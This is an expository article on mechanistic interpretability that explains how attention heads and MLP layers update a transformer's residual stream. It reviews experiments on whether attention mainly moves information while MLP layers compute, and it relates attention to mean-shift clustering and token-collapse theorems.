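# Attention heads as soft clustering, and the division of labour between attention and MLP layers

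## What attention heads and MLP layers do to the residual stream

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence, usually a piece of text, into a set of vectors and then revises those vectors layer by layer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) proposed it for machine translation, and almost all large language models now use versions of it. Transformers alternate between attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. MLP stands for "multilayer perceptron", and these layers are also called feed-forward layers.

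Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which computations a trained network performs. Researchers in the field interpret the same few equations for attention and MLP layers in different ways. A common account is that attention brings related pieces of information together and MLP layers compute on the result. Some researchers go further and describe attention as soft clustering, which means assigning items to groups by degrees instead of all or nothing. Others hold that attention also does a good deal of computing, or that either kind of layer could do the other's job.

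### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. A lookup table called the embedding gives each token a starting vector, and from then on the model keeps one vector for each position in the sequence. In OpenAI's GPT-3, each vector has 12,288 entries and passes through 96 blocks, each with one attention layer and one MLP layer. After the last block, a matrix converts the vector at each position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

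Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at a position the residual stream, and describes layers as "reading from" it (multiplying it by a matrix) and "writing to" it (adding a vector). At any depth, the stream equals the starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. What one layer writes therefore stays available to every later layer, unless some layer adds its negative. Some MLP neurons may erase what they read in this way, since their output weights point almost opposite to their input weights.

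With $H$ for the vectors of all positions together, Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write one block as two updates:

$$H' = H + \mathrm{Attn}(H)$$

$$H_{\text{next}} = H' + \mathrm{MLP}(H')$$

The order matters because the MLP layer receives vectors that the attention layer of the same block has already updated. But in the Pythia family, according to *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024), both layers of a block take the same input, so the MLP layer receives attention output only from earlier blocks.

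### Attention heads

An attention layer consists of several heads, 96 of them in each layer of GPT-3, which run side by side and each add their own output to the stream. Take one head and one position $i$, and let $x_j$ be the residual stream at position $j$. The head multiplies $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query and multiplies each $x_j$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The score of position $j$ is the dot product of the two, divided by the square root of their length $d_k$:

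$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The division keeps long vectors from producing huge scores, which would leave the next step with almost no gradient to learn from. That next step is the softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The sum stops at position $i$ because a model that predicts the next token must not look ahead. The resulting weights are positive and sum to one (hence the comparison with soft clustering), and together they make up the attention pattern. Finally the head takes the weighted average of the visible positions, after passing each through two more matrices:

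$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The four matrices act only in two pairs, and Elhage and colleagues built their framework on this. The product $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$ determines where the head attends, and they call this side of the head the QK circuit. The product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ determines what the head reads from an attended position and what it writes at the current one, and they call this side the OV circuit. In their one-layer models, they traced both circuits out to the vocabulary. The QK circuit then becomes a table of how strongly each token attends to each other token, and the OV circuit becomes a table of how attending to a token shifts each logit. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the names for the two matrix products themselves, which is more practical in a deep model.

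Each head also works with vectors much smaller than the residual stream. In GPT-3, queries, keys and values have 128 entries each and the stream has 12,288, so one head can carry at most 128 independent directions of the information at a position.

A head's output is a linear function of the vectors it averages if the attention pattern is held fixed. To fix the pattern, we can run the model once, record the weights $a_{ij}$, and reuse them on a second run whatever the input. Elhage and colleagues did this with attention-only models, which made the entire path from tokens to logits linear. In normal operation, the pattern depends nonlinearly on the input. Each score multiplies one position's vector by another's, and the softmax makes every weight depend on the scores of all the visible positions.

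### MLP layers

An MLP layer multiplies the stream at one position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear activation function $\sigma$ to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Leaving out a constant term at the end, one can write it as a sum over neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_u \sigma(w^{\text{in}}_u \cdot x + b_u)\; w^{\text{out}}_u$$

Each neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its input vector, passes the result through $\sigma$, and adds that multiple of its output vector to the stream. Vaswani and colleagues used the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Many current models instead have gated neurons, which *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) describes as taking two different dot products with the stream, applying $\sigma$ to one, and multiplying the result by the other. In both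 designs, the nonlinearity is in the neuron. Without it, an ungated layer's two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix.

An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and MLP layers account for about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

MLP layers apply the same weights at every position and process one position at a time. Attention is the only operation in the model that moves information between positions. In the code walk-through *Transformers for software engineers*, from Made of Bugs, the attention function takes the whole list of position vectors, and the MLP function takes a single vector. An MLP layer can therefore respond to a combination of two words only if some attention head has already put information about both into the same vector.

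(Both kinds of layer also normalise the stream before they read it, which means dividing it by a measure of its own spread. Strictly speaking this is one more nonlinearity. Most analyses treat it as a change of scale.)

### An example with three positions

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the mixture. We can work through a version of this by hand with two-dimensional vectors. If the first coordinate stands for "Nobel" and the second for "Peace", the three words of "The Nobel Peace" start out as (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

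The head's query is 2.08 times the second coordinate, its key is the first coordinate, and its OV circuit copies the first coordinate and drops the second. (This head finds "Nobel" by its content, unlike Heimersheim and Nanda's head, which looks one position back.) From the position of "Peace", the scores are 0 for "The", 2.08 for "Nobel" and 0 for "Peace". Their exponentials are 1, 8 and 1, so the weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The weighted average of the OV outputs is (0.8, 0), and adding it to the stream gives (0.8, 1), which contains information about both words.

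The neuron computes ReLU($x_1 + 2x_2 - 2$), which is 0.8 at this position. The other rows below come from texts that lack one or both of the words.

| Text | Third position at the start | Head adds | Stream after the head | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Nobel Peace | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0) | (0.8, 1) | 0.8 |
| The World Peace | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| The Nobel Committee | (0, 0) | (0.33, 0) | (0.33, 0) | 0 |
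| The World Committee | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

No linear function of the stream could replace this neuron, even with a constant added, because any such function that is zero in the last three rows is also zero in the first.

How much the head copies from a word depends on the current word, though. It gives "Nobel" a weight of 0.8 when the current word is "Peace" and only a third when it is "Committee", because the score is a product of the two features. This product also matters if we double the vector for "Nobel" to (2, 0). If we keep the old weights, the head's output at "Peace" doubles from 0.8 to 1.6. If the head recomputes the weights, the score doubles as well, the weight on "Nobel" rises to 64/66, and the output is about 1.94.

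### Features and superposition

Each coordinate in the example is a feature, meaning a direction in the residual stream that represents one property of the text. In a real model, features need not line up with the coordinates, because the stream's coordinate axes have no special role in the architecture. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices to match would give the same model. Researchers usually assume that the stream is approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

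The example's neuron also needs a third independent direction in which to write "the next word is Prize", but a two-dimensional space has only two. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied how networks handle this shortage. In one experiment, they trained small networks to compress 20 artificial features into 5 dimensions and then recover them. A linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A network with a ReLU at its output did the same when features were always present. As the researchers made the features sparser, so that each was zero on most inputs, the ReLU network began to store more than five, at first by placing two features in exactly opposite directions.

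Elhage, Hume and their co-authors use "superposition" to mean representing more features than there are dimensions, in directions that are no longer all at right angles. This causes interference, since one active feature looks like several others being slightly active. However, rare features are seldom active together, and a ReLU with a negative bias can remove the small false activations. Superposition would also explain why many MLP neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. How far this toy-model result applies to large models is less clear, as they acknowledge.

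### Ablation, patching and replacement

To ablate a component, researchers overwrite its output with something uninformative and see which behaviour disappears. In the example, zero ablation of the head makes the stream at "Peace" equal to (0, 1), and the neuron does not activate. But zero is an arbitrary value and can push a real model into states it never otherwise enters, so many researchers use the component's average output over a dataset instead. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that using the average has the further advantage of removing only the information that varies across the dataset, which keeps what is common to all of it, such as general grammar.

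Activation patching replaces an internal value with the one the same component produced on a different input. Copying the head's output from "The Nobel Peace" into a run on "The World Peace" switches the neuron on. Copying it into "The World Committee" has no effect, because the neuron also requires "Peace". Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this case. They explain that when two components are both necessary, restoring only one in a corrupted run shows no effect, and that finding both requires corrupting each one separately in a clean run. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) patched a trained transformer that classifies sounds. They took the output of its first MLP layer on a vacuum cleaner and inserted it into a run on rain. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the model changed its answer.

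A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to undo superposition. It expands an activation $x$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$ and rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero on any given input.

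A transcoder has the same form and penalty, but it is trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so it can stand in for the layer as a wider and sparser version. Dunefsky and colleagues wanted it for tracing circuits, because the connection between two transcoder features is a number that one can read from the weights and that is the same for every input. Cross-layer transcoders also learn to predict contributions to the outputs of all later MLP layers (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026).

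Much of the appeal of transcoders comes from the belief that single neurons are too polysemantic to interpret, and that belief has weakened. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared 13 openly available transcoders with the MLP layers they imitate. In late layers, around half of the features active at any time were near copies of individual neurons. Only these features reliably reappeared when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start.

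## The view that attention moves information and MLP layers compute on it

Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that "the fundamental action of attention heads is moving information." They based this on the split between a head's QK circuit, which determines where it gets information, and its OV circuit, which applies only a linear map to that information. The models they studied most closely had no MLP layers. They reported much less success in understanding MLP layers and called this a major weakness of their work.

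Other researchers have described both attention's role and that of the MLP layers. By 2023, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, already called it existing theory that attention moves and extracts information while MLP layers compute and retrieve facts. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe heads as "sophisticated routers and information integrators". In their example, heads bring "Golden Gate" to the position of "Bridge", and an MLP layer combines the two into a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic write in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that MLP layers process information within a position and that attention layers "conditionally move and process information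 between context positions". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write that attention modules "primarily route, aggregate, and compose information across token positions", whereas MLP layers often transform features and retrieve facts.

"Primarily", "often" and "and process" all leave room for heads that do more. Beckmann and Queloz grant in footnotes that the dot product and the softmax make attention nonlinear, and that heads also transform the information they carry. They still treat MLP layers as the main place for such work, because these layers have larger matrices and most of the parameters. A layer's parameter count shows how much it could compute, but is only weak evidence of how much it does compute on a given task.

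### Three claims that share one description

The statement that attention moves information and MLP layers compute on it may mean just that information moves between positions only through attention. This follows from the transformer's equations, so no experiment on a trained model could refute it. It leaves the division of labour largely open, because a head could also do any amount of computation on the information it moves.

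A moderate version holds that MLP layers do most of the task-specific nonlinear work. (The qualifier "task-specific" is needed because the softmax is nonlinear in every head on every input.) Suppose one head copies from a word $a$ and another from a word $b$, and neither changes its attention weights much from one text to the next. The position they write to then receives a sum of the form $f(a) + g(b)$. Anything that depends on the combination of the two words usually has to come from a nonlinear step at that position, like the neuron that responded to "Nobel" and "Peace" together. It would count against this version if heads, on a good range of ordinary tasks, wrote answers that no MLP layer had yet helped to form, or if models kept their abilities when linear maps replaced the MLP layers that come after heads have gathered the information.

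The strong version is that heads only copy, meaning that a head's output contains only what was at the attended positions, passed through a fixed linear map, and the attention pattern only selects those positions. One well-established counterexample would refute it, such as a head whose choice of where to attend already amounts to the answer. The hand-built "Nobel" head comes close, because how much it copied also depended on the current word. A few heads like this in a real model would not refute the moderate version.

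### Comparing years in GPT-2 small

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) provide one of the clearest early examples in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. They gave GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which should continue with a two-digit number above 32. Across 10,000 such sentences, the model assigned 81.7 percentage points more probability to later years than to the start year and earlier years combined.

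To find the components responsible, they used path patching, a kind of activation patching that changes what one component passes to another and leaves its other connections alone. They took the replacement values from the same sentences with a start year ending in 01, so a component that had promoted years after 32 would instead promote years after 01. The model's resulting errors show how much that component mattered. They found seven attention heads, in layers 5 to 9, and the last four MLP layers, 8 to 11 (counting from 0). When only this circuit's connections received the true year and everything else received the 01 version, the difference was still 72.7 points. When they reversed this, it fell to −36.6, which means the model gave the wrong years more probability.

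The heads in the circuit attend from the last position to the final two digits of the start year. Hanna and colleagues examined what the heads write there using the logit lens, which multiplies a component's output by the matrix that turns the final stream into logits. For a start year of 1732, the heads they examined favoured "32" over every other token. MLP layers 9 and 10 favoured the years above 32, and MLP layer 11 favoured roughly the fifty years after 32. MLP layer 8 affected the logits mainly through the later MLP layers. Patching its direct path to the logits reduced performance by 14%, while patching its paths through the other MLP layers reduced it by 39%.

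The comparison in layer 10 takes more than one neuron, because each neuron adds a fixed list of token preferences that the start year can only scale up or down. The combined output of the ten most important neurons, out of 3,072 in the layer, is enough for a rough greater-than comparison.

Hanna and colleagues are cautious about calling this mathematics, since the MLP layers may simply look up which years they have memorised as later than a given one. GPT-2 also uses the same circuit for "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where it wrongly predicts later years. The moderate claim is compatible with this, because a lookup that depends on the start year is also nonlinear computation.

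The heads do slightly more than copy. In the model's embeddings, the years 02 to 09 are separate from the rest, while in the outputs of the relevant heads all the years lie in one ordered sequence. The heads also affect the logits directly, though weakly. When Hanna and colleagues erased all linearly readable information about the start year from the heads' outputs, the probability difference dropped only from 81.7 to 64.7 points. If the heads copied the year in a simple linear code for the MLP layers to read, the drop should have been much larger, so we understand which tokens these heads attend to better than what information their outputs carry.

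### Arithmetic in 2023 and 2024

Researchers have tested the division of labour most often on addition. Stolfo and colleagues asked GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, questions like "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" They replaced the output of each attention and MLP layer, one position at a time, with its output from a question about other numbers. The replacements affected the model's answer most in the first MLP layer at the two numbers, in attention layers 11 to 18 at the last position, and in the MLP layers around layer 20, also at the last position.

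This experiment alone cannot show whether a component carries the operands or the sum, because new operands usually mean a new sum. The researchers therefore repeated it with pairs of questions that have the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A component that carries the operands should still have an effect in these pairs, but one that carries only the sum should not. The MLP layers in the second half of the model, at the last position, accounted for 40.2% of the total MLP effect (on a logarithmic measure) in the original experiment, but only 4.4% when the answer was held fixed. The effect of attention hardly changed. In three other models, the share from these MLP layers fell from 33.5–43.2% to 5.8–7.5%.

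The late MLP layers were important when GPT-J had a sum to work out, but much less important in the controls. Their share was 8.7% when the model only had to repeat a number from the prompt ("Paul has...") and 4.2% for factual questions, where early MLP layers at the subject mattered more. However, Stolfo and colleagues patched each attention layer as a whole, so they could have missed an individual head that did something unusual.

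In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual heads and neurons, mainly in Llama 3 8B. They found a circuit that reproduces 96% of the model's performance on the four basic operations, measured using the correct answer's logit. For addition, the circuit needs only six of the model's heads. We can follow the circuit through the prompt "226 + 68 =", which is split into four tokens.

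At "226", the first MLP layer adds numerical properties to the token's vector. For example, one of its neurons responds to numbers above 100 and another to numbers that end in 8, so 226 activates only the former. The "+" position supplies the operation, which matters later because about 45% of the important late neurons for each operation are unique to that operation.

The neuron for numbers that end in 8 activates at "68". The model could compute the sum at this position, because 226 comes earlier in the text and a head could copy it there. To rule this out, Nikankin and colleagues cut off all earlier attention into the position for the head that later reads from it. The circuit worked as well as before, so the head copies only information about the number 68 from this position.

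A head in layer 2 moves the operation to the "=" position, a head in layer 15 moves the second number there, and a head in layer 16 moves the first. Each head attends to a single earlier position on every prompt. From layer 16 onwards, the MLP layers raise the logits of suitable answers, and about 200 neurons per layer (1.5% of them) are enough to do this. Each of these neurons responds to some pattern in the numbers. One might respond to sums between 250 and 300, and another to sums that end in 4. Neither pattern is unique to 294, but 294 fits more of the patterns than any other answer and gets the highest logit.

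Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and assigned 91% of the important neurons to a recognisable type. One such neuron, in layer 24, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. When they removed all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the prompts that the type applied to fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Accuracy presumably fell no further because several other types apply to any given prompt.

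Multiplication fits this view less neatly. Its circuit needs 20 heads, seven of them in layers 16 to 22, where the MLP layers are already computing the answer. There is less evidence that those heads only fetch operands, because the tests of single positions covered only the three heads that all four operations share.

### Why addition needs an MLP layer at all

In a sense, a model could add two numbers by copying alone. If it stored each number as a length along one direction, two heads that copied 226 and 68 to the same position would leave 294 there, because the residual stream adds up whatever the heads write. If $s$ is this total, the model could then give each candidate answer $t$ the logit $2ts - t^2$, which is linear in $s$. This logit equals $s^2 - (t-s)^2$, so it is highest for the correct answer.

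This also affects how to interpret one piece of Nikankin and colleagues' evidence. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the answer from the stream. The probes succeeded only at "=" and only from layer 16 onwards, which the researchers took as a sign that the MLP layers write the answer there. But the first number also arrives at layer 16, and a linear probe could do some of the adding itself.

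Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, suggest why models don't rely on a linear code to add numbers. In preliminary tests, the linear part of GPT-J's number code was so noisy that adding with it would be considerably less accurate. The model also represents each number as a point on each of four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the combination of the circles and the linear part a helix.

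The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, at 36 degrees per unit. On it, 7 sits at 252 degrees and 5 at 180. The angles add up to 432, one full turn plus 72 degrees, which is the place of 2, the last digit of 12. But adding two points as vectors does not add their angles. That takes products, as in

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b,$$

and two copying heads that write into the same stream cannot supply them. Something nonlinear has to act on what they bring.

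In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute most of this step to MLP layers 14 to 18. The outputs of these layers fit the helix of the sum increasingly well, and they affect the logits mostly through later layers. Layers 19 to 27 then turn the helix of the sum into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the trigonometric identity in the weights, however. The helix of the sum also had less causal effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other models, which they suspect is because Llama uses gated neurons.

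Their account of the heads is more mixed than "attention moves, MLP layers compute" suggests. Of the 20 heads that matter most in GPT-J, 11 bring the two numbers to the last position. Five others, mostly in layers 24 to 26, attend to the last position itself, so they move nothing between positions. They act as another linear map, passing the finished sum on to the logits. The remaining four, in layers 15 to 18, output the two numbers and the sum together, and Kantamneni and Tegmark say these heads may help compute the sum. Four is a low estimate, because the researchers tried to put as few heads as possible in this group and stopped once their simplified heads had almost 80% of the original effect.

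The helix account and the "bag of heuristics" account differ on whether the model follows one method or many small rules. I think they differ less than they seem to, because a neuron that responds to sums ending in 2 can be described either as a heuristic or as reading the helix's period-10 circle. In both accounts, most of the computation happens in MLP layers, after attention has moved the numbers to where they are needed.

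### Removing attention once the numbers have arrived

*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) tests this view more directly, using sums with three-digit answers in Llama 3 8B. Yan set the output of every attention layer from a chosen depth onwards to zero, at all positions, and left the MLP layers running. With attention removed from layers 18 to 32 (counting from 1), the model still solved at least 99.9% of the problems it had solved before, but it solved almost none when attention was also removed from layer 17.

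Nikankin and colleagues number layers from 0, so Yan's layer 17 is their layer 16, where they found the head that fetches the first number. The match may be off by one, since Yan's text and results table place the boundary one layer apart. Either way, the model can do this task without nearly half of its attention layers once the operands are in place, and the MLP layers do whatever computing remains. This is about the strongest evidence for the moderate claim, although it does not show how much of the sum already exists at the boundary.

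Beyond that depth, Yan could also edit single digits of the answer. For example, subtracting the direction for a tens digit of 2 from the last position's stream and adding the direction for 5 changed the output from 423 to 453. The directions depended on context. One learned from answers in the 400s failed in the 700s until Yan applied a suitable rotation. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) repeated Stolfo and colleagues' interventions on Llama 3, Olmo 2 and Gemma 2, then searched for neurons that add digit by digit in the MLP layers after the operands arrive.

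*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a model that cannot do the arithmetic even though the operands reach the output position. The suspected reason is that its attention and MLP layers do not behave distinctly enough. If so, a model has to learn the division of labour. Stolfo and colleagues had earlier seen a hint of this in Pythia 2.8B, where the late MLP layers became important for three-operand sums only after fine-tuning had raised accuracy to about 40%. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a study of modular addition in a small transformer, probes could recover the answer after the second MLP layer but not before it.

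Nearly all of these experiments use numbers that the model reads as single tokens. Gemma 2 splits numbers into digits, and Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that such a model needs additional steps to combine the digits. Some of those steps must involve attention, and such a model may not follow the same sequence of fetching first and adding afterwards.

### Attention as transport in a newer model

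Arithmetic prompts state the operands explicitly. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) studied something the model has to infer, the language of a passage. The prompt includes a table that pairs languages with symbols (Spanish might go with 7), and the model has to answer with the symbol for the passage's language. Mazaheri wanted to know whether information about the language is at the final position all along and a gate makes it usable, or whether other components bring it there.

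The main model was Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers. Every fourth layer has standard attention, and the others use a gated delta net, which also passes information between positions but takes less compute. Mazaheri copied activations from runs on passages in another language and measured how far that language's name rose in the ranking of tokens a few layers later. The effect was largest at layer 39, where copying the full stream raised the name by 1.908 on a logarithmic scale, roughly an eightyfold improvement in rank. Copying the attention output alone raised it by 1.618, or 85% as much, while copying the MLP output lowered it by 0.400. None of the MLP outputs tested in this range of layers raised it.

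The effects of separate patches are not additive in a nonlinear network, so the 85% is not strictly a share. Mazaheri also did not trace the route from the passage to the final position. An MLP layer could not have moved the language from the passage, which makes the MLP result less surprising than it looks, but the test also shows that these layers did not produce the language locally.

How much information the attention layer moved depended on the question. Mazaheri compared the task with a control prompt that had the same passage and table but did not require the language. In the control, the effect of the attention output at layer 39 was about a sixteenth as large, 0.098 compared with 1.610. Some of the information still reached the final position, because a linear probe could identify the language there. But heads that only copied, using an attention pattern that ignored the task, would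 have moved the same amount in both cases.

Kamath and colleagues' earlier diagrams of how features influence one another treated attention patterns as fixed. This kept the influences linear but left out why heads attend where they do. They found that this omission made the diagrams useless on many prompts. For a multiple-choice question, the diagram showed that the answer "B" came from the "B" in the list of options, but not why the heads had picked B over A and C, which is the hard part of the question.

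## The view that attention clusters tokens

On the clustering view, a token attends most to the tokens whose vectors resemble its own. Averaging over similar vectors makes them even more similar, so over many layers the tokens should gather into groups. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) calls the appearance of clusters "somewhat natural" for this reason.

In a simplified model of attention, tokens provably form clusters. The model omits much of a transformer, including the MLP layers, so it matters which of its results still hold when researchers add the missing parts back.

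### From mean-shift to attention

Mean-shift is a clustering algorithm that does not need to know the number of clusters in advance. It places a smooth bump of width $\sigma$ on every data point, adds the bumps up into an estimate of how dense the data are, and moves each point uphill to the nearest peak. Points that reach the same peak form a cluster. With Gaussian bumps, as Carreira-Perpiñán (2015), in *A review of mean-shift algorithms for clustering*, explains, an uphill step replaces the point $x_i$ with a weighted average of the data, using the weights

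$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_m e^{-\lVert x_i - x_m\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}.$$

These weights are positive and sum to one. If the data had come from sampling the bumps, $w_{ij}$ would be the probability that $x_i$ came from the bump at $x_j$. This is the most exact sense in which attention is soft clustering, though attention assigns each token to other tokens rather than to a short list of groups. Groups appear only once many tokens have moved together.

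Ordinary mean-shift moves a copy of each point toward higher density and leaves the data in place. Blurring mean-shift moves the data themselves, so each step uses the positions the previous step produced. Attention resembles the blurring version because each layer computes its keys from vectors that earlier layers have updated.

To get from one to the other, set the query and key matrices and the combined value-output matrix to the identity, and give every token's vector length 1. The squared distance between two tokens is then

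$$\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 = \lVert x_i\rVert^2 + \lVert x_j\rVert^2 - 2\,x_i\cdot x_j = 2 - 2\,x_i\cdot x_j,$$

and the Gaussian becomes

$$e^{-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2} = e^{-1/\sigma^2}\, e^{x_i\cdot x_j/\sigma^2}.$$

The first factor is the same for every $j$, so it cancels when we divide by the total. This leaves the softmax of $\beta$ times the inner products, where $\beta = 1/\sigma^2$. Researchers call $\beta$ the inverse temperature. A high $\beta$ corresponds to narrow bumps and makes each token attend almost only to its nearest neighbours, while at $\beta = 0$ each token attends equally to all tokens.

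The match with mean-shift requires vectors of unit length. If the lengths differed, the Gaussian would keep a factor $e^{-\lVert x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$ that the softmax lacks, and attention would give long vectors more weight than mean-shift does. Normalisation in a real transformer makes the lengths roughly equal, but it sets them to $\sqrt{d}$ for a stream of $d$ dimensions. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d}$, as is usual, then leaves $\sqrt{d}$ times the cosine, so the effective $\beta$ grows with the width of the model.

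### Three tokens on a circle

In this example, three tokens lie at 0, 20 and 120 degrees on the unit circle, $\beta = 4$, and the head's output replaces each token. The token at 0 degrees has inner products of 1, 0.940 and −0.5 with the three tokens. Multiplying these by 4 and exponentiating gives 54.6, 42.9 and 0.14, and dividing each by their total gives the first row of weights.

| Token at | Weight on 0° | Weight on 20° | Weight on 120° | New angle |
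|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.559 | 0.439 | 0.001 | 8.9° |
| 20° | 0.438 | 0.557 | 0.005 | 11.5° |
| 120° | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.989 | 119.4° |

The averages lie slightly inside the circle, and rescaling them to length 1 does not change their angles. One step reduces the gap between the two closest tokens from 20 degrees to 2.6 and hardly moves the third token. A second step puts the tokens at about 10.3, 10.3 and 118.8 degrees.

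After ten steps the third token is still more than 100 degrees from the pair, but the pull grows as the gap closes, and all three merge within thirty steps. Carreira-Perpiñán describes the same pattern for blurring mean-shift in general, where the data quickly collapse into tight clusters that then move slowly towards each other until every point coincides. Anyone using the algorithm for clustering therefore has to stop it before the clusters merge.

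A transformer adds the head's output to the token instead of replacing the token with it. In the example, each token still moves in the same direction but only about half as far, so the tokens are at 4.4, 15.8 and 119.7 degrees after one step.

### Early claims about trained models

*FLSL*, a 2023 paper on vision transformers, described self-attention as a generalised form of mean-shift. In *Deja Vu*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed this view for language models. To make these models faster, they predicted which heads and neurons each token needs and skipped the rest. In the OPT models, which have up to 175 billion parameters, they could skip up to 80% of the heads and 95% of the MLP neurons for a given input with similar results. To explain why so many heads can be skipped, they hypothesised that "the attention head is performing mean-shift clustering".

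The argument compares two update rules. Let $m(y)$ be the average of the token vectors, weighted by how strongly the current token $y$ attends to each. Mean-shift repeats $y \leftarrow m(y)$ until $y$ stops changing. If the head's value matrix is the identity, a transformer layer with its residual connection and normalisation computes $\mathrm{Normalize}(y + m(y))$, and $y$ stops changing when it points in the same direction as $m(y)$. The attention scores still depend on learned query and key matrices, so each head would bring together tokens that are neighbours in its own projection of the residual stream.

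However, no single head in a large model meets the condition on the value matrix, because a head has far fewer independent directions than the residual stream. Liu and colleagues illustrated the hypothesis with the attention patterns of three heads on one sentence. Two heads concentrated on particular words and one spread its attention fairly evenly. These patterns are compatible with clustering, but also with most other accounts of what heads do.

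*Attention-based clustering* (Maulen-Soto, Boyer and Marion, 2025) studies whether attention can learn clusters from data in a more controlled setting. The researchers generated tokens from two Gaussian clouds and trained a two-head attention layer, without labels, to output a vector close to each token it received. Each head used one learned vector for both queries and keys, and the value matrix was the identity. When a head's vector equals the centre of a cloud, tokens from that cloud attend to each other, and the head returns approximately their average. The paper proves that gradient descent finds the two centres, up to a change of sign that doesn't affect the layer's output.

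The proof requires two centres at right angles and heads without a softmax. It also assumes that each head's vector starts at right angles to the centre the other head will learn, and choosing such a start requires knowing the centres. In experiments with arbitrary starting points, adding a training penalty that kept the two heads apart solved this problem. This clustering differs from mean-shift because the layer stores the centres in its weights. Maulen-Soto and colleagues also studied a layer with identity matrices and nothing to learn. It could still move tokens towards the centres of whatever mixture the current input came from, which is closer to the three-token example.

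### Eventual collapse and long-lived clusters

Most of the theorems concern a continuous version of the example, in which time $t$ stands for depth:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_{x_i}\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j\Big), \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta x_i\cdot x_j}}{\sum_m e^{\beta x_i\cdot x_m}}.$$

The projection $P_{x_i}$ removes the part of the update that points along $x_i$, which keeps the token on the unit sphere. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2026) derives the same equation from blurring mean-shift and reviews what mathematicians have proved about it.

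The central theorem is that all tokens converge to a single point. It holds for any number of tokens, any $\beta \ge 0$, three or more dimensions and almost every starting position. The proof uses the quantity $\sum_{i,j} e^{\beta x_i\cdot x_j}$, which is largest when all tokens coincide and never decreases as they move. The tokens therefore converge to a resting state. Every resting state other than the single cluster is unstable, so almost no starting position leads to any of the others.

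If all the tokens start in one half of the sphere, they converge exponentially fast. Randomly placed tokens almost surely start this way when there are no more tokens than dimensions, which would include any GPT-3 prompt of up to 12,288 tokens, the model's number of dimensions. But the guaranteed rate shrinks like $e^{-\beta}$, so for large $\beta$ little convergence is guaranteed within GPT-3's 96 blocks.

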